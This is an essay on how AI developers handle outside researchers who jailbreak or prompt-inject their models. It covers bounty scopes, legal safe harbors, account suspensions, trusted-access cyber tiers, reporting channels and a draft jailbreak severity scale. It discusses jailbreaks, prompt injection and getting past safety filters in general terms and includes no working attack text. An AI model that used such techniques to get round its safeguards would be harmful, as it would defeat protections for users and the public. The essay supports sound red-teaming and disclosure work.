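| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no authority to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

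Of the 264 companies, only 11 mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted them. A company may still fix AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't include AI flaws in its policy, yet it fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. A researcher reading the policy beforehand could not have known that Cursor would fix it.

Companies tend to accept flaws that their policies define by the damage to a system, and to exclude flaws defined by what the model writes. The same flaw can therefore be accepted or rejected depending on how a tester describes it. Suppose a tester gets a shop's assistant to reveal another customer's order. Many companies would reject her report if she called it a jailbreak, but every company that mentions access to other customers' data would accept it if she reported it as that. A drafter can avoid this inconsistency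 by defining the scope by outcomes and letting testers reach them by any method the rules don't prohibit.

The narrow scopes also exclude many of the problems that reach the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The gap is large even allowing for the source of the incidents, a public database that relies heavily on news reports and so probably contains too many embarrassing chatbot responses and too few unpublicized break-ins.

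The study covers policies up to August 2025, and companies revise them often. At least twenty made AI-related changes in 2024. The researchers couldn't examine private programmes. The counts in the table are small enough that one company could change the jailbreak figure by nine percentage points.

### The reasons for excluding flaws

Eight companies excluded findings that had no demonstrable impact, which is reasonable when a jailbreak only produces something like a rude poem. Google also excluded jailbreaks on the ground that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", but a session that produces usable instructions for a weapon could harm people who have never used the chatbot. A better rule is to require evidence that the answer would help someone do harm. Five of the companies most open to AI reports already make exceptions to their exclusions when a finding involves demonstrable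 harm.

Seven companies excluded behaviour that they considered normal for the product. Language models invent facts, so a company can fairly decline to take a report of every false date. Piao and colleagues compare this with spell-checkers, since nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in an abusive letter. The comparison fails once a company has built a safeguard against the behaviour. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for fraudulent bank messages can't call it normal when a tester obtains one.

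Five companies excluded results that testers could not reproduce consistently. Consistency is the wrong test for a system whose answers vary at random, though companies do need some way to reject false findings. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak has an independent 1 percent chance of working. A reviewer who tries it five times has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing it work (1 − 0.99⁵), while an attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), unless the company closes his account first. The company should ask the tester how often the prompt worked and in how many attempts, then repeat the test enough times to check.

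Testing rules written for software can make it harder to collect evidence of how often an AI system fails. IBM tells researchers to stop once they have established that a vulnerability exists. Anthropic's disclosure policy limits them to what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" it. One demonstration is usually enough to show that a database leaks records, and stopping there protects the people in those records. A tester who wants to report a rate has to continue after her first success, so the permission should state how many times she may repeat the test.

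Two companies excluded flaws because they could not patch them. OpenAI said that model problems are not separate faults it can fix directly. That justifies not promising a repair by a certain date, but it is a weak reason to refuse the report. A company that knows about a flaw it can't repair can still watch for people using it or remove a risky feature. Google's claim that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible is also a weak reason to refuse reports, since a partial fix can still make an attack slower and more expensive.

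Four companies cited low risk. GitHub, for instance, accepted some risk as a trade-off between security and ease of use. A company is entitled to make that choice, but it is a problem to make it for a whole category of flaws before seeing the reports. Priceline, the travel company, reviews AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone can exploit "in a meaningful way". This takes more staff time, but it lets the company pay for a serious example of a usually trivial flaw.

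Most of these are better reasons to withhold a reward than to forbid the test. A company that uses one list of exclusions for both decisions may withdraw legal protection from work that it only meant not to reward. Eight companies in the study, including OpenAI and GitHub, directed reports of AI problems to a separate channel that offered no reward. Such a channel is useful, but the permission should also say that the safe harbor covers people who use it.

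The company should also state in the permission where to report problems in a model it rents from another developer. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies either forward these reports to the developer or disclose whose model they use and point researchers to the right policy.

### What public law adds

Legislators have so far done little to replace these private promises. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

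*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the advocacy group Disclose.io, reviewed ten bills from seven American states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers, and none contains a safe harbor for authorized security research that uses an AI model.

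Disclose.io fears that the bills will lead developers to refuse more requests from security professionals, though it admits that this effect is an inference. A Michigan bill, for example, lists among the risks a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the target's owner authorized the work. But the bill's threshold is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which no ordinary test comes near. Developers were also refusing security professionals' requests before anyone drafted the bills. The fear is plausible, but the bills probably matter less than the developers' existing caution.

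Connecticut's law has the best wording. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond the access granted, that impairs data or a system, so an authorized test is not a cyberattack. This only excludes the test from a category of risk that the developer must plan for. The developer may still block the tester or close her account. The review also concerned people who use a model to test other software, so it contains little about people who attack the model itself.

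The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to protecting good-faith researchers. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give selected independent evaluators access to their models, and not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing and publishing that meet certain conditions. However, signing is voluntary, and the promises do not cover researchers who have only opened an account.

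In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime, and campaigners have long asked Parliament to add a defence for good-faith researchers. With or without that reform, a company's written authorization is valuable to a British tester because access must be unauthorized to count as this offence.

### Rewriting a vague clause

An invented company might publish this:

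> Researchers may test our services if they comply with all applicable laws and our terms of service, and if we determine, in our sole discretion, that they are acting in good faith. Model behaviour is out of scope.

The terms of service forbid the testing that the first sentence seems to allow. The reference to "all applicable laws" leaves the tester to work out which laws matter. This is common. Of the policies in the study that set legal requirements without mentioning AI, three quarters named no law. "Model behaviour" could mean anything the chatbot writes.

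If the company runs its own model, it could publish this instead:

1. You may test our customer chatbot for any behaviour that our usage policy prohibits. You may repeat a successful prompt up to 20 times to measure how often it works.
2. You must not try to produce sexual images of children, open other customers' data or test another company's systems. If you come across any of these by accident, stop and call the number below.
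3. We authorize this testing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws. We waive any claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and any part of our terms or usage policy that would forbid the testing.
4. We will not sue you or threaten to sue you for testing under these rules, or for breaking them by accident if you tell us promptly.
5. If someone else takes legal action against you over this testing, we will confirm in writing that we authorized it. We cannot protect you from prosecution.
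6. If we disagree with you about whether you acted in good faith, the mediator named below will decide. If we change these rules, the old ones still apply to tests you have already done.
7. We pay only for the flaws on our reward list, but these promises cover all the testing described in rule 1.

The limit of 20 attempts is a compromise. If a prompt works half the time, 20 attempts will show that it is a serious problem. If it works once in 100 attempts, 20 will probably show nothing more, so the tester should be able to ask for a higher limit.

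## Keeping researchers' accounts open without letting attackers in

An automated monitor may suspend a tester's account because of what she typed, even if the company keeps its promise not to sue her. This safe harbor can't prevent the suspension unless the company has set up the monitor to recognize researchers' accounts.

The promise also gives her no practical way to get the account back. She could argue that the company had waived the rules it suspended her for breaking. She might be right, but a court probably wouldn't rule until after her project was due to end.

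Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a second promise, the technical safe harbor. A company that makes it does not suspend or restrict the accounts of researchers who follow its testing rules, and restores any account it suspends by mistake. They say the difficulty is telling researchers from attackers without great expense.

### Who a filter catches

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 belong to attackers and 2,000 to researchers who test its safeguards. Its filter flags 90 percent of the attackers, 60 percent of the researchers and 0.1 percent of everyone else. The company then lets researchers register, and 70 percent do. It exempts registered accounts from the filter's penalties, so the last column excludes those accounts.

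| Group | Accounts | Flagged at first | Flagged once 70% of researchers are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Researchers | 2,000 | 1,200 | 360 |
| Everyone else | 997,500 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 2,650 | about 1,810 |

At first, only 17 percent of the flagged accounts belong to attackers, and 45 percent belong to researchers. If the company suspended every flagged account, about five in six suspensions would be mistakes. The numbers are invented, but any filter that looks for something rare has this problem. This one wrongly flags only one in a thousand ordinary customers, but there are 997,500 of them, so they account for more than twice as many flags as the attackers do.

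Registration's main benefit is that 840 researchers whom the filter would have flagged keep their accounts. It also raises the attackers' share of flagged accounts to about 25 percent, but most of the rest still belong to ordinary customers. Even if every researcher registered, the attackers' share would reach only 31 percent. A company that registers its researchers still needs a better filter or a person to check the flagged accounts.

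Registration is also attractive to attackers. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs the researcher and the public $500 in lost work, so that sparing 840 people saves $420,000. Suppose also that an attacker does $100,000 of damage if nobody stops him, and that the filter would have stopped him nine times in ten. Each registered attacker then adds $90,000 of expected damage, so the scheme is worthwhile if it admits at most four. If an attacker can do $1 million of damage, registering one adds $900,000 of expected damage, more than twice what the scheme saves.

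The right exemption therefore depends on the subject, and registration should never excuse requests about nerve agents. As with staff testers, the company can exempt registered accounts from only the automatic penalty and let the filter keep recording. An employee then reviews anything outside the research the tester described.

### The technical safe harbor of 2024

In the model text by Longpre and colleagues, the company promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It also makes four commitments:

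1. It will not limit research because the results may be against its interests.
2. It will offer an access programme with independent, open and timely review of research proposals.
3. It will offer an open appeal to anyone whose account it restricts for alleged misuse.
4. It will reinstate researchers whom it finds it has penalized for good-faith work.

The first commitment is hard to enforce because a company that closes an account to avoid embarrassment is unlikely to give that as its reason. The last two are more useful because they help even testers who didn't know about the access programme when the filter caught them.

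An appendix to the paper outlines how this could work. Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether a chatbot will write fraudulent bank messages. Before she starts, she files a form with her name, university and collaborators, the key that identifies her account, the forbidden topics she will ask about, and the dates of her testing. When the filter flags her, the company looks for the form and could suspend her at once if she hadn't filed one. Because she has, it checks whether she belongs to a recognized research institution, whether her prompts fit the topics and dates on the form, and whether she has broken the disclosure policy, for example by publishing a flaw without notice.

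If the researcher passes, the company would normally leave her account open. If it still has concerns, it can suspend her account and give her supervisor its reasons. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with written criteria and a deadline, such as 30 days. She reports her findings through the same platform, so the company can match each report to the form and the prompts.

Comparing a researcher's prompts with the form is the best part of the proposal. An attacker can invent a research plan, but he has to commit to it in advance, and a plan to study bank fraud wouldn't justify a request for ransomware. The weakness is that genuine researchers also depart from their plans. A tester looking for fraudulent messages may notice that the model gives out home addresses, and her most interesting prompts will then be outside her plan. She should be able to add a topic in a minute,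 and the company should record when she does.

The worst part is the requirement that researchers belong to a recognized institution. Reid Southen, the artist who lost his Midjourney accounts and co-wrote the paper, probably would not have met it.

### Checking people in advance

An identity check shows a company who someone is, which is useful even though the company would like to know more. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page on the company's scheme for security professionals, an individual needs a physical passport, driver's licence or similar card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone the company has banned can quickly get a new email address, but these checks make it harder for him to return, and he knows that the police could find him.

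An identity check doesn't show what an applicant intends. Many criminals have valid passports, and those who don't can pay someone who does. They can also steal an account that has already passed the check. This is why OpenAI requires individuals in its scheme to sign in with a physical security key, a small device that a thief can't copy remotely. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify.

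A company can also let universities and nonprofits decide which researchers to trust. Longpre and colleagues suggest giving these institutions their own keys to the model. A university would review a student's plan, issue her a key and answer for any misuse traced to it. The company would no longer have to read every application, and it couldn't turn down a project because it disliked the research question. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in social media research, as the intermediary for independent access to Meta's user data.

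Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could choose very few partners or leave out its critics. They suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the partners. A university answerable for misuse also has reasons to be overcautious. If one careless student can lose the whole department its access, the ethics committee will prefer unambitious projects. The agreement should therefore limit the penalty to the misused key, unless the university ignored warnings.

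None of this helps a tester without an institution. A nonprofit could vouch for her after reading her earlier reports. It would learn more about her from those than from a university email address.

### After the filter flags an account

Instead of closing an account, which is the bluntest penalty, a company can block one answer, slow the account down, withdraw access to one model or suspend use for a day. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, suspicious cyber activity above a set threshold can lead to a temporary loss of access to particular models. A researcher can still use other models in the meantime.

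Milder penalties can spoil a test if the company applies them silently. OpenAI sometimes sends a risky request to a fallback model. A tester who doesn't know about the switch would attribute the fallback model's refusals to the model she meant to test. According to OpenAI's help page, the user may see a message about the switch. A tester who sees one should record it with her results.

A warning is even less of a burden. The company tells the user which rule she seems to have broken, links to the registration form and suspends her only if she continues without registering. Most curious customers would stop there. But a warning also gives an attacker more attempts. If each of his prompts has a 2 percent chance of working, 20 prompts give him a 33 percent chance of at least one success, and a warning that allows ten more raises it to 45 percent. He may also learn what sets off the filter, so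 the warning should name the rule but not the prompt. Requests about mass-casualty weapons should get no warning.

An employee then reviews the flagged conversation alongside the research plan, if there is one, and decides what to do. If each case takes 15 minutes, the 2,650 flags in the example would take about 660 hours, or a month's work for four people. Registration would reduce this to about 450 hours. Without a plan, a reviewer has only the ambiguous text that the filter flagged, so hiring reviewers without registering researchers would correct fewer mistakes.

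Reviewers also need to see the conversations. Anthropic requires data retention for its security scheme, with an exception for some organizations, so that it can monitor misuse. This requirement has limited where the scheme is available. In October 2026 most customers could not use it on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, because Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Retention also has a disadvantage for testers, because Anthropic can read about a flaw in its own product before the tester has decided how to report it.

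The last resort is an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The tester explains what she was doing and sends her plan or notes, the company sends its evidence, and the reviewer gives a written answer by a deadline. The reviewer should come from outside the company, at least when the research criticized it. Attackers will appeal too, and the company must be able to trust any reviewer who has to see dangerous prompts, which makes independent review expensive. A smaller company could ask a university to hear the few appeals that involve research and handle the rest itself.

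Thirty days is a long time to be without an account, so during an appeal the company could let the researcher read and download her old work but not send new prompts. This would give an attacker very little. If her appeal succeeds, she should get back her unused credit and any special approvals as well as her login.

### The schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies now run trusted access programmes, which give vetted people a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI began its programme in February 2026. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered more permissive models for legitimate defensive work but still held approved users to the company's ordinary policies. In April OpenAI added tiers, the highest of which included access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained for security work.

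Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But at first, only vetted vendors, organizations and researchers could use the more permissive model. By late November, OpenAI was judging applications partly by the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity, which is a sensible criterion but still requires OpenAI to choose among applicants.

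In August OpenAI divided the programme, now part of its Daybreak security products, into two tiers. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* describes Daybreak Blue as a way to use the company's main models with some of the security controls off, while Daybreak Red members may "go on offense". Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October. By the beginning of December the tiers looked like this:

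| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Confirming flaws, studying malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs | Identity check and physical key for individuals; review of organizations |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses, not individuals | Authorized attacks on systems, controlled research into flaws | Separate approval, and another for the newest cyber model |
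| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Much the same as Daybreak Blue | Photo identity for individuals; business details and login security for organizations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Evidence of testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Detailed review with the US government |

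Under Anthropic's evidence requirements, a testing firm can qualify with one recent credit for a flaw in the public catalogue, or with a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks separate testers from impostors better than a passport does, because faking a career takes much longer than making up a story.

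Approval doesn't remove every block. OpenAI's reduced restrictions stay off until the user turns them on. Its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards for Blue members. Individuals can't apply for Red, so they may fall further behind with each release.

Approved users must also follow each company's usage policy. OpenAI forbids them to test systems without authorization or to pass their access on to customers. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. In a September email that a recipient posted online, Anthropic (2026) said ransomware development would stay blocked whatever a user's status. It also gave the recipient a form for contesting blocks on permitted work, a modest appeals process for single requests.

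Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though it said in December that high demand was slowing Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Longpre and colleagues objected to the same phrase in legal safe harbors.

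### Neither scheme is for people who test safeguards

Both programmes serve people who use a model to find flaws in other software. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. A chatbot user doesn't own OpenAI's model, so she would need separate permission to attack it. Anthropic's approval covers security work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, and independent bug bounty research within the programme's rules. In these descriptions, neither company promises to leave an account open if its owner tries to jailbreak the model.

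A jailbreak tester would gain little from joining, since she needs the safeguards left on. She might also lose her approval, because her prompts would make it look as if she were abusing it.

Bounties protect some of these testers, but someone who studies a subject that no bounty covers depends on the company's tolerance. A company that already runs a verification portal could fill this gap cheaply by adding a tier that leaves every safeguard on and changes only how the company responds to a flag. Applicants would get no extra capability, so the company could ask them for less proof than it asks of penetration testers.

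### The August 2026 lockout

On 19 August 2026, nine days after OpenAI launched the Blue tier, people who had already passed its checks began to report that they had lost access. Roughly a dozen users gave similar accounts in a thread on the company's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. The page that had shown them as approved now showed a prompt to start verification. Several said they had received no notice. One had used the service for one day, and another for more than a month.

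OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. Several tried and failed. One said that the identity check succeeded but the system marked every attempt as a failure, and that it allowed no more after the third. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user says that support staff confirmed the fault and told them to reapply. The new application came back as ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the old approval nor change the new result. (Some posts appear in both threads, so adding the two together would count people twice.)

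OpenAI confirmed the main facts on its help page of 20 August. It said it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts, called this its own error and apologized. Anyone who reapplied would have to meet the current requirements and might not be approved. The page also said that verification allowed no retries or appeals. By mid-November some people could try again, but support staff still could not override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

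The apology leaves unclear what went wrong. OpenAI may have accidentally deleted valid approvals, or the fault may have let in people who did not qualify, whom OpenAI removed once it noticed. The wording and the number of people who failed when they reapplied fit the second explanation slightly better. But several users said the verification system was broken, which would also explain the failures.

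No good evidence supports the claim that everyone who lost access lived outside the United States and Europe, since none of the people who posted in these threads named a country. Location might still explain some of the refusals, because OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region. The posts also can't show how many people the fault affected, as users who verified again without trouble had little reason to write.

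This did less harm than a ban would have. Users who lost trusted access kept their ordinary accounts and chats, so they could go on working with the standard safeguards. But the company made them bear the risk of correcting its own mistake. It could have left the old approvals in force for 30 days while people verified again, and told anyone it found had never qualified which requirement they failed.

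An earlier case suggests the trouble wasn't limited to one fault. The user who wrote *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* lost access on 7 July because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. OpenAI told the user by email to contact support if there had been an error, but support replied that it could not override the verification result. A programme that refers people to support should give support staff the power to correct errors.

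### Who cannot pass the checks

These rules exclude some good-faith researchers. OpenAI doesn't accept applicants under 18, although teenagers do find software flaws. Both companies require individuals to have a paid plan, and OpenAI also requires a physical key. These costs are a greater burden for a student in Lagos than for an engineer in California. Researchers who use a pseudonym must give the company their real name, perhaps just before they publish something that embarrasses it.

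Other applicants fail because of where they live or whom they work for. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists an organization's legal environment among the reasons for refusing it, along with the risk that somebody could divert the model's capabilities or compel access to them. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the highest tier, though Anthropic says it is working to admit more organizations abroad.

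Compelled access is a reasonable worry when the scheme gives researchers a powerful tool for attacking software. An honest researcher may live under a government that can order her to hand the tool over, and a background check would not reveal this. After the June directive against foreign users of Fable 5, an American company also has to consider whether its own government will object.

These reasons are much weaker for someone who tests safeguards. She uses the same product as every other customer in her country and only needs the company to keep her account open. A hostile government that took over her registration would gain some extra attempts at a jailbreak, which it could also get by opening more accounts. A company that sells its chatbot in a country has little reason to refuse registration to safeguard testers there. It also has a reason to want them, because researchers have found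 that safeguards can fail in less common languages, and many speakers of those languages live far from the companies' offices.

### What counts of bans and appeals can show

Figures for bans, appeals and reversals would help show how often companies suspend the wrong people, but they give only a minimum. Suppose a company reports that it closed 100,000 accounts in six months, received 3,000 appeals and reversed 600 closures. If the reversals were correct, it made at least 600 mistakes, or 0.6 percent of all closures.

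The 20 percent success rate among appeals can't be applied to all closures, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal than criminals, who can just open another account. The true error rate could still be well above 0.6 percent, since many innocent people never appeal and a reviewer who sees only the flagged prompts may repeat the filter's mistake. These figures aren't enough to estimate the true rate.

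These figures are even less informative about researchers. If 200 of the 100,000 closed accounts belonged to good-faith testers, the company could have been right or wrong about all 200 without much effect on the total. Counting closures by reason, such as "cyber abuse", would narrow the question but still group testers with criminals.

Counts of bans and successful appeals miss some mistakes. The people caught in the August lockout lost their trusted access but kept their accounts, so a count of bans would leave them out. OpenAI also allowed no appeals against verification decisions at the time, so there were no successful appeals to count. A company may also restore accounts without waiting for an appeal. *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users* describes such a case but says that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of accounts. The article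 is on an obscure website and is too weak a source to rely on alone.

A random sample would give a better estimate of how many closures were mistakes. The company could draw 500 of the 100,000 closures and have outside reviewers examine each one, with the power to ask the account's owner for an explanation. If the reviewers found 25 mistakes, the error rate would be about 5 percent, and probably between 3 and 7 percent. At 5 percent, about 5,000 closures would be wrongful, roughly eight times as many as the appeals had revealed.

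The sample would probably contain only one researcher, so the company would have to count researchers separately. Registration makes this easy. With 1,400 registered testers, the company could have the reviewers examine every suspension among them, then publish how many were wrong and how many days each person waited to get back in. This would miss researchers who never registered, but the company could find some of them by asking everyone who appeals whether they were testing the model.

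## Handling reports: severity, secrecy and publication

A tester who finds a flaw without losing her account still depends on how the company handles her report. Someone has to acknowledge it, reproduce her result, rate the flaw's severity, fix it, warn other companies whose models share it, and agree with her on what she may publish. The process can fail at any of these steps, and often she will know only that nobody has replied.

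### The first reply

A good first reply comes from a person within a few working days and gives a case number, someone to write to and a date for the next message. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of technical flaws within three business days. But the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models and directs jailbreak reports to a separate email address, with no stated deadline. Anthropic's bug bounty rules of May 2026 give a different address for jailbreak reports, so a researcher who finds both has to guess which one to use.

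Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a developer a jailbreak that concerns chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This is too strong for Anthropic, which says it welcomes such reports by email. But an email address with no deadline and no clear promise to the sender is only a small improvement on having none.

In October 2025, for example, Barton-Cooper reported a flaw in a model to xAI. The company excluded model problems from its bounty programme and told researchers to email them to a safety address, which he did. By his account, the automated reply confirmed only that the address existed. Someone at xAI may have read the report and fixed the flaw without telling him, but he had no way to know and little reason to send the company his next finding.

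He and Gleave also tried the reporting tools inside Google's products. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which provides no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. Another is a form for unlawful content, with a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both are for complaints about a single answer, and neither lets a researcher describe a method that works on hundreds of questions.

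A company can test its reporting inbox by having someone send a harmless report from an unfamiliar address every few months and timing the reply. It should also offer an encrypted form, because a working method for getting weapon instructions doesn't belong in a mailbox that dozens of employees can open.

### Repeating the result

An employee needs more than the prompt to repeat a reported result. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how she reached the model, for example through a website or another company's product. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box.

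The forms ranged from 7 questions (OpenAI's bug bounty) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems). A short form means more follow-up questions for the company's staff, but a long one makes some reporters give up. A company can require the few essential facts and make the rest optional.

Only two of the 12 forms asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to. They were from Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws. Staff need the answer to decide what to work on first, since a jailbreak that will appear on X tomorrow is more urgent than one its finder will keep quiet for a month.

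Only one system, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance on sexual images of children. Possessing or sending such an image may itself be a crime, so a reporting form has to include a question about these images before the reporter attaches anything, and direct her to the proper authority.

When this stage fails, the researcher usually receives only the message "could not reproduce". The company should say which version it tested and how many times, and ask the researcher for more detail before closing the case. It should also test the version she used, because an update may have removed the flaw by accident and another could bring it back.

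### A scale for severity

Software companies can rate a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent when the US government suspended Fable 5. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Its levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

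- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score, 4, is for expert-level results, or for help that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score falls if only some of the results work and it takes an expert to pick them out.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
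- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The grader adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. If the capability gain is 0, the grading stops and the jailbreak is at level 0. The company may raise the provisional level but never lower it. It might raise it because an output is dangerous in itself, because no remedy is likely soon, or because the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another unfixed jailbreak.

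Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it just before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak could have been rated critical. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today rates 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a grade is meaningful only with its date and a list of the tools the grader used for comparison.

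This makes sense for software flaws, which owners can repair once they know about them. It also means that a jailbreak's grade can fall even if the company does nothing, because competitors have released models that give the same help without one.

Adding the scores is simple, but it can put jailbreaks in a strange order. Suppose, for illustration, that all four axes run from 0 to 4:

| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
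|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trick that helps beginners a little | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Expert-level method, reported in confidence | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| The same expert-level method after a leak | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The public trick scores more than twice as high as the expert-level method, even though it gives attackers little they didn't already have. The company could correct this by raising the second jailbreak's level, but that would rely on the company's judgment, which the scale was supposed to make more consistent.

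The last two rows differ only in whether the jailbreak is still secret. A company that sets its deadlines by the total score would work slowly on the expert-level method, then have an emergency if someone leaked it. It would do better to set deadlines by the score the jailbreak would have if it were public.

Software security has had the same trouble with single scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two other systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw soon, and SSVC helps an organization decide what to do about it, both of which are different from rating how severe the flaw is.

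### Who should grade

Anthropic's draft doesn't say who should grade reports, so the developer will usually do it. A developer would prefer a low grade, to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits and perhaps a government order, while a researcher would prefer a high one. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which covers biological threats, the company grades submissions with an internal rubric and decides by its "sole criteria and discretion".

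Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric that an expert in the field could apply. A researcher who disagreed with her grade could appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, a senior leader would have to approve the decision, and the override would be counted in published statistics. This is a good arrangement, though a biology rubric can't disclose everything. It could say that an answer must be accurate, complete and better than a textbook, but it shouldn't list the steps that a dangerous answer must contain.

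Anthropic improvised an outside review of the Amazon finding by asking Katie Moussouris for her opinion. She has said the company isn't paying her, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her itself, and only after the dispute had started. A company would get more credible reviews if it named its outside graders in advance and paid them the same whatever they concluded.

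Outside experts are expensive, and few people can judge instructions for a nerve agent. The experts could therefore grade only disputed cases and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the company's grades. Suppose that in a sample of 20 they agree with the company on 6, grade 12 higher and grade 2 lower. If experts who disagreed with the company were equally likely to grade higher or lower, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 1 percent of the time, so the company's grades are probably too low.

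A publication deadline also limits the grader's power. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in other people's software. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view. But it aims to publish details of the worst flaws after 30 days and of all others after 45, so a maintainer who understates a flaw delays publication by only 15 days. Anthropic's biology bounty, by contrast, sets no date after which researchers may publish, and a low grade can leave a researcher unrewarded and still bound to secrecy.

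### The fix

The grade should determine how fast the company acts. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It gives no deadlines for the lower levels. Gleave's organization finds that developers set their own timetables and don't guarantee they will act.

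As a preliminary measure, the company could use a stricter classifier or temporarily disable one feature. Either measure will block some honest users, so the company should replace it once it has trained something more precise. Then it should tell the researcher what it changed and invite her to test again. It should also add her prompts to the set that staff run on every new model before release. Otherwise the flaw can return in the next version, and the company may not find out until somebody reports it again.

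An AI company can protect its users from a flaw faster than a software company can. After a program's owner releases a patch, each user still has to install it, so Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. A chatbot runs on the company's own computers, so a new classifier can protect every user on the same day.

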